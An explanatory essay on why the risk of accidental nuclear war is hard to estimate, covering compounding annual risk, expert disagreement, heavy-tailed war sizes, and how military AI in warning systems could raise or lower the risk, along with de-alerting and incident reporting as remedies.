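A constant annual risk *p* compounds over the years as a weapon's failure rate does over repeated uses. The table shows the cumulative risk for several values of *p*, including the median, mean and extremes of the fault-tree model's range.

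| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.9% | 9% | 24% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 7% | 52% | 89% |

Two analysts who estimate the annual risk of accidental nuclear war at 0.1 and 2 per cent differ by less than two percentage points. If the annual risk stays constant, their estimates imply risks of about 3 and 45 per cent over 30 years, a difference of roughly 42 points.

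Disagreements compound when an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts and forecasters estimated how likely hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China were to escalate from one level to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. If one person gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance and another gives each step 1 per cent, their overall estimates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

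The actual answers differed even more. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of all-out nuclear war were 20 orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out war would take an average of 11 seconds to occur by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Some participants probably used the smallest numbers to mean "practically impossible", but the gap between estimates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion can reflect a real disagreement.

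Compounding a single best guess of the annual risk can also mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 3.9 per cent. Compounding the average, 2 per cent, gives a 45 per cent risk over 30 years. But compounding the two rates separately gives 3 and 70 per cent, which average only 36 per cent. If 30 years then pass without an accidental nuclear war, the low rate becomes about three times as likely as the high one, and the analyst's estimate for the following year falls from 2 to 1 per cent, even if the world has not become any safer.

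The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it differs from year to year, one has to multiply each year's chance of avoiding war and subtract the product from 1:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ)

| Annual risk | Over 30 years | Over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 26% | 45% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade | 16% | 18% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every decade | 51% | Over 99% |

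If the risk kept halving, the total would never go much above 18 per cent. Any constant risk makes nuclear war inevitable in the long run, as is commonly argued, but a risk that falls fast enough does not. A single bad year can add more to the total than all the others combined. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year for 29 years and 20 per cent in one other year, the total is 22 per cent, nearly all of it from that one year.

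### No wars to count and no agreed comparison

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of cases. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment researchers doubt its relevance because Japan did not know that such weapons existed. Near misses could help, but they are hard to interpret. The 1983 false alarm, for example, can be read as a failure of the warning system or as a success for the people who checked it.

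Analysts also disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a probability. Counting only the Cuban missile crisis gives one US-Russian crisis in 50 years, while counting two other tense periods triples the rate. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had similar trouble choosing a base rate, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not solve this, because the probabilities then depend on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. In an online exchange about the war in Ukraine, Peter and Josh gave the example of a forecaster who might divide the results of a nuclear detonation into "contained" and "large-scale war", and give each 50 per cent. But "contained" could mean a one-off accident, or fighting limited to one battlefield, one region, Ukraine, or Ukraine and its neighbours. If the forecaster lists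 these five outcomes separately alongside large-scale war, the chance of large-scale war falls to one in six without any new evidence.

Peter and Josh recommend breaking the problem into parts, which can help. NATO and Russia have a long record of confrontations without direct combat, which helps to estimate the chance of a conventional war between them. There is no such record for the later steps, from conventional war to nuclear use and from there to all-out war.

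### Secrecy, adaptation and new technology

Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The fault tree therefore applies American figures from 1977 to 1983 to both sides and to later decades. The sensors and procedures have changed since then, so the rates probably have too. A government could use its own recent figures instead, but it would still have to guess its opponent's.

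Opponents also react to each other, and an estimate that treats their behaviour as fixed leaves this out. The fault-tree model assumes that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a US-Russian crisis, though they might do so to provoke a war. If one country finds a better way to track submarines, the other may put more missiles on alert, which changes the risk again.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The Carnegie Endowment researchers cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022, which gave a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Fear of nuclear war apparently led the United States to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia against using them. Russian troops then withdrew from the city without being surrounded, so the condition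 in the forecast was never met, and it is impossible to tell whether 50 per cent was a good estimate.

### Wars in which a few dominate the total

A long-term estimate of deaths also depends on the likely size of a war, and past wars vary enormously in size. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War had 16.6 million. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, the distribution of war sizes is so uneven that the average may be mathematically infinite.

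This sounds strange, because a war can't kill more people than exist, but a simple model shows what it means in practice. Suppose every war kills at least 1,000 people, and wars 100 times larger are 10 times rarer. About 1 war in 10 then exceeds 100,000 deaths, and 1 in 100 exceeds 10 million, which is not far from the historical record. In this model, the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths, even though they are rare.

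In this model, the average is 100,000 deaths if no war can exceed 10 million, and 1 million if the limit is 1 billion. The average therefore depends mostly on the largest war the analyst considers possible, and a record of small wars provides almost no information about that. A century of data could give a reasonable average, which a single later war could multiply several times.

Wars this uneven also make it hard to recognise a trend. Relatively few large wars between states have occurred since 1945, a pattern historians call the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether chance could explain this. He assumed that the frequency and sizes of wars had followed the same pattern throughout, simulated many possible histories, and checked how unusual the real one looked.

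Since the Second World War, a new large war has begun on average every 12.8 years. In the simulations, long periods with so few large wars occurred fairly often by chance. Large wars would have to keep starting at this rate for about another 100 years before 95 per cent of the simulated histories had more of them than the real one. The data end in 2003, so that point would come around 2103 at the earliest.

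Clauset's result is consistent with the view that nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions may have made war less likely, so it does not show that the peace is luck. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need less time to detect a change. But if detecting a change in ordinary wars takes 100 more years of peace, a few years without a nuclear accident can hardly show whether AI has made nuclear weapons safer. If AI raised the annual risk of nuclear war from 1 to 1.2 per cent, the chance of 30 years without one would fall only from 74 to 70 per cent.

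### AI could raise or lower the risk

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, write that AI could affect the risk of nuclear escalation through its use in nuclear command and warning, in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. They concentrate on conventional forces because these often share equipment with nuclear ones. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant to help in a conventional war could disable a satellite that also supports nuclear forces, and the country that owns it might respond as if a nuclear attack were coming.

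AI in nuclear warning could also make a false alarm like the one in 1983 more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train missile-detection software on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. The simulations might leave out whatever causes the next false alarm. Automation bias could then make a future officer less willing than Petrov was to call the warning a malfunction. Governments might also reduce the number of officers on watch, or remove them altogether.

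Better tracking could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Countries rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike, so that they can retaliate. If a government thinks an opponent's AI can find these weapons, it may feel pressure to use them before it loses them.

The same article gives reasons to doubt that AI will increase the risk. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a person in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Fear of an accident could make officials more cautious about AI in nuclear systems than in other systems. However, a government that doubts its ability to retaliate may accept more automation, because it fears an attack would leave people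 no time to respond.

AI might also reduce the risk directly by helping operators explain a false alarm sooner. The fault-tree model shows why AI could either lower or raise the risk. If leaders have *w* minutes to decide and operators need *y* minutes on average to explain a low-level alarm, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). The times below are invented.

| | Decision time | Average time to explain | Still unexplained |
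|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 14% |
| AI speeds up checking | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2% |
| AI speeds up war | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Both | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 14% |

If AI halves both times, the two effects cancel out, and a small change in either would determine whether AI made the world safer or more dangerous. The formula also assumes that the software's explanations are correct. If the software sometimes dismissed a real attack, a government might stop trusting it or respond by putting more weapons on alert.

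According to the roundtable article, people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, when it has become more reliable. AI in warning systems might therefore increase the risk of accidental nuclear war for some years and then reduce it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and suggests that AI may affect all three. AI may give attackers new abilities, make complicated systems harder to understand and shorten the time to respond, but the same software can help defenders. If it raised threat by 20 per cent and lowered vulnerability by 20 per cent, risk would fall by 4 per cent. If it lowered vulnerability by only 10 per cent, risk would rise by 8 per cent. Nobody can currently measure either effect accurately enough to tell which case is true.

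The arguments that AI could raise the risk seem more specific than the arguments that it won't, which depend largely on governments behaving sensibly. This difference is some reason for caution, but it may partly reflect what researchers choose to study. According to the roundtable article, there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment. Simulated crises with language models do not provide that evidence, because their results change so much with the wording and the rules.

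### Alternatives to a single figure

A range conveys uncertainty better than a single number, but an ordinary range still requires a probability for everything inside it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a method that allows for ignorance. "Belief" is the share of possibilities that the evidence supports, and "plausibility" is the share that it has not ruled out. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6.

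The same method could apply to false alarms. Suppose investigators examine 100 of them and find that AI contributed to 5, played no part in 60, and may or may not have contributed to the other 35. AI therefore contributed to between 5 and 40 per cent of them. A report that gave only the midpoint would not show that better records could narrow the range considerably. But this method cannot account for types of failure that investigators have not thought of.

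Scenarios can help to find such failures. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that analysts first imagine in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe, and only then estimate the losses and probabilities. Several independent teams should do this, because a convincing story can make people forget the alternatives. In the Carnegie Endowment workshops, participants stressed how uncertain escalation was. Yet their numbers implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that all-out war, if it came, would follow the path they each thought most likely. For every crisis, the participants chose at least five different paths between them.

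Incident reporting would provide facts instead of judgements. The Federation of American Scientists recommends incident reporting and audit logs, and the roundtable article proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet officers met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Governments could report how often warning software raised a false alarm, how long operators took to explain it and whether anyone overruled the software. This would improve estimates for the early steps of a fault tree but reveal little about the last step, because leaders rarely face a convincing false alarm and governments might hide their most embarrassing incidents.

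Safety margins need the least forecasting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that the United States and Russia should take missiles off high alert, because leaders would have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch and would have to rely on error-prone sensors. Barrett and colleagues tested two similar measures in their model.

| Measure | Median annual risk if one country acts | If both act |
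|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep missile submarines far from the other country | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower the alert level half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The percentages are uncertain, but it is easy to see why these measures reduce the risk. Keeping submarines farther away gives leaders more time, and missiles that are not ready to launch cannot be fired in response to a false alarm. A measure can halve the annual risk whether that risk starts at 0.1 or 2 per cent.

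But safety margins can also create risks. A country might pretend to withdraw its submarines and then use them in a surprise attack, and two countries that had lowered their alert levels might race to raise them in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues therefore want more analysis of how such steps affect deliberate war, according to their institute's summary. Scouras (2019) goes further in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, saying that researchers often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing arsenals, would help or harm.

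### Whether rough numbers help

Williams and colleagues make a good case for using numbers despite these problems. Avoiding numbers does not remove the uncertainty, and it makes the estimate easier to misunderstand. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs thought it had a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable. In a 2018 survey, people's interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

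Numerical estimates can also show where people agree. The Carnegie Endowment participants disagreed enormously about the chance of nuclear war, but they were more consistent about which steps mattered most. Their answers suggested that preventing countries from putting nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis was an overlooked opportunity. A Lawfare article about AI and human extinction presents the same idea as a general method of breaking an unprecedented disaster into parts that have precedents and estimating each part.

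Critics reply that an estimate made by multiplying guesses is still a guess. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a legitimate estimate needs either comparable past events or a well-supported theory, and that AI extinction has neither. There is somewhat more evidence for nuclear war, because false alarms and crises have occurred, but the objection still applies to estimates of how likely an alarm is to lead to a launch. The forecasters have a good reputation, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, not the next 20 years, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

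A numerical estimate can also seem more reliable than it is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that when an expert gives a probability of AI catastrophe on television, viewers take it for a measurement, when it expresses only the expert's confidence. Adding a range may not help if newspapers print only the middle value.

Rough numbers are most useful when every plausible value leads to the same decision. Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk of inadvertent nuclear war by a tenth, and that such a war would kill 10 million people. At an annual risk of 0.02 per cent, the bottom of the fault tree's range, the measure would save an average of 200 lives a year at $5 million each. At 7 per cent, the top of the range, it would save 70,000 lives a year at about $14,000 each. American transport regulators have valued a life saved at more than $10 million, so the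 measure would be worth its cost at either end of the range.

This reasoning fails if the measure might increase the risk, as AI in nuclear warning might. A government considering such software would learn more from an experiment than from another survey about 2045. It could give experienced watch officers a realistic false alarm like the one in 1983, some with AI advice and some without, and count how many in each group reported a malfunction. The experiment would also need simulated real attacks, because officers who dismissed every warning would get every false alarm right.
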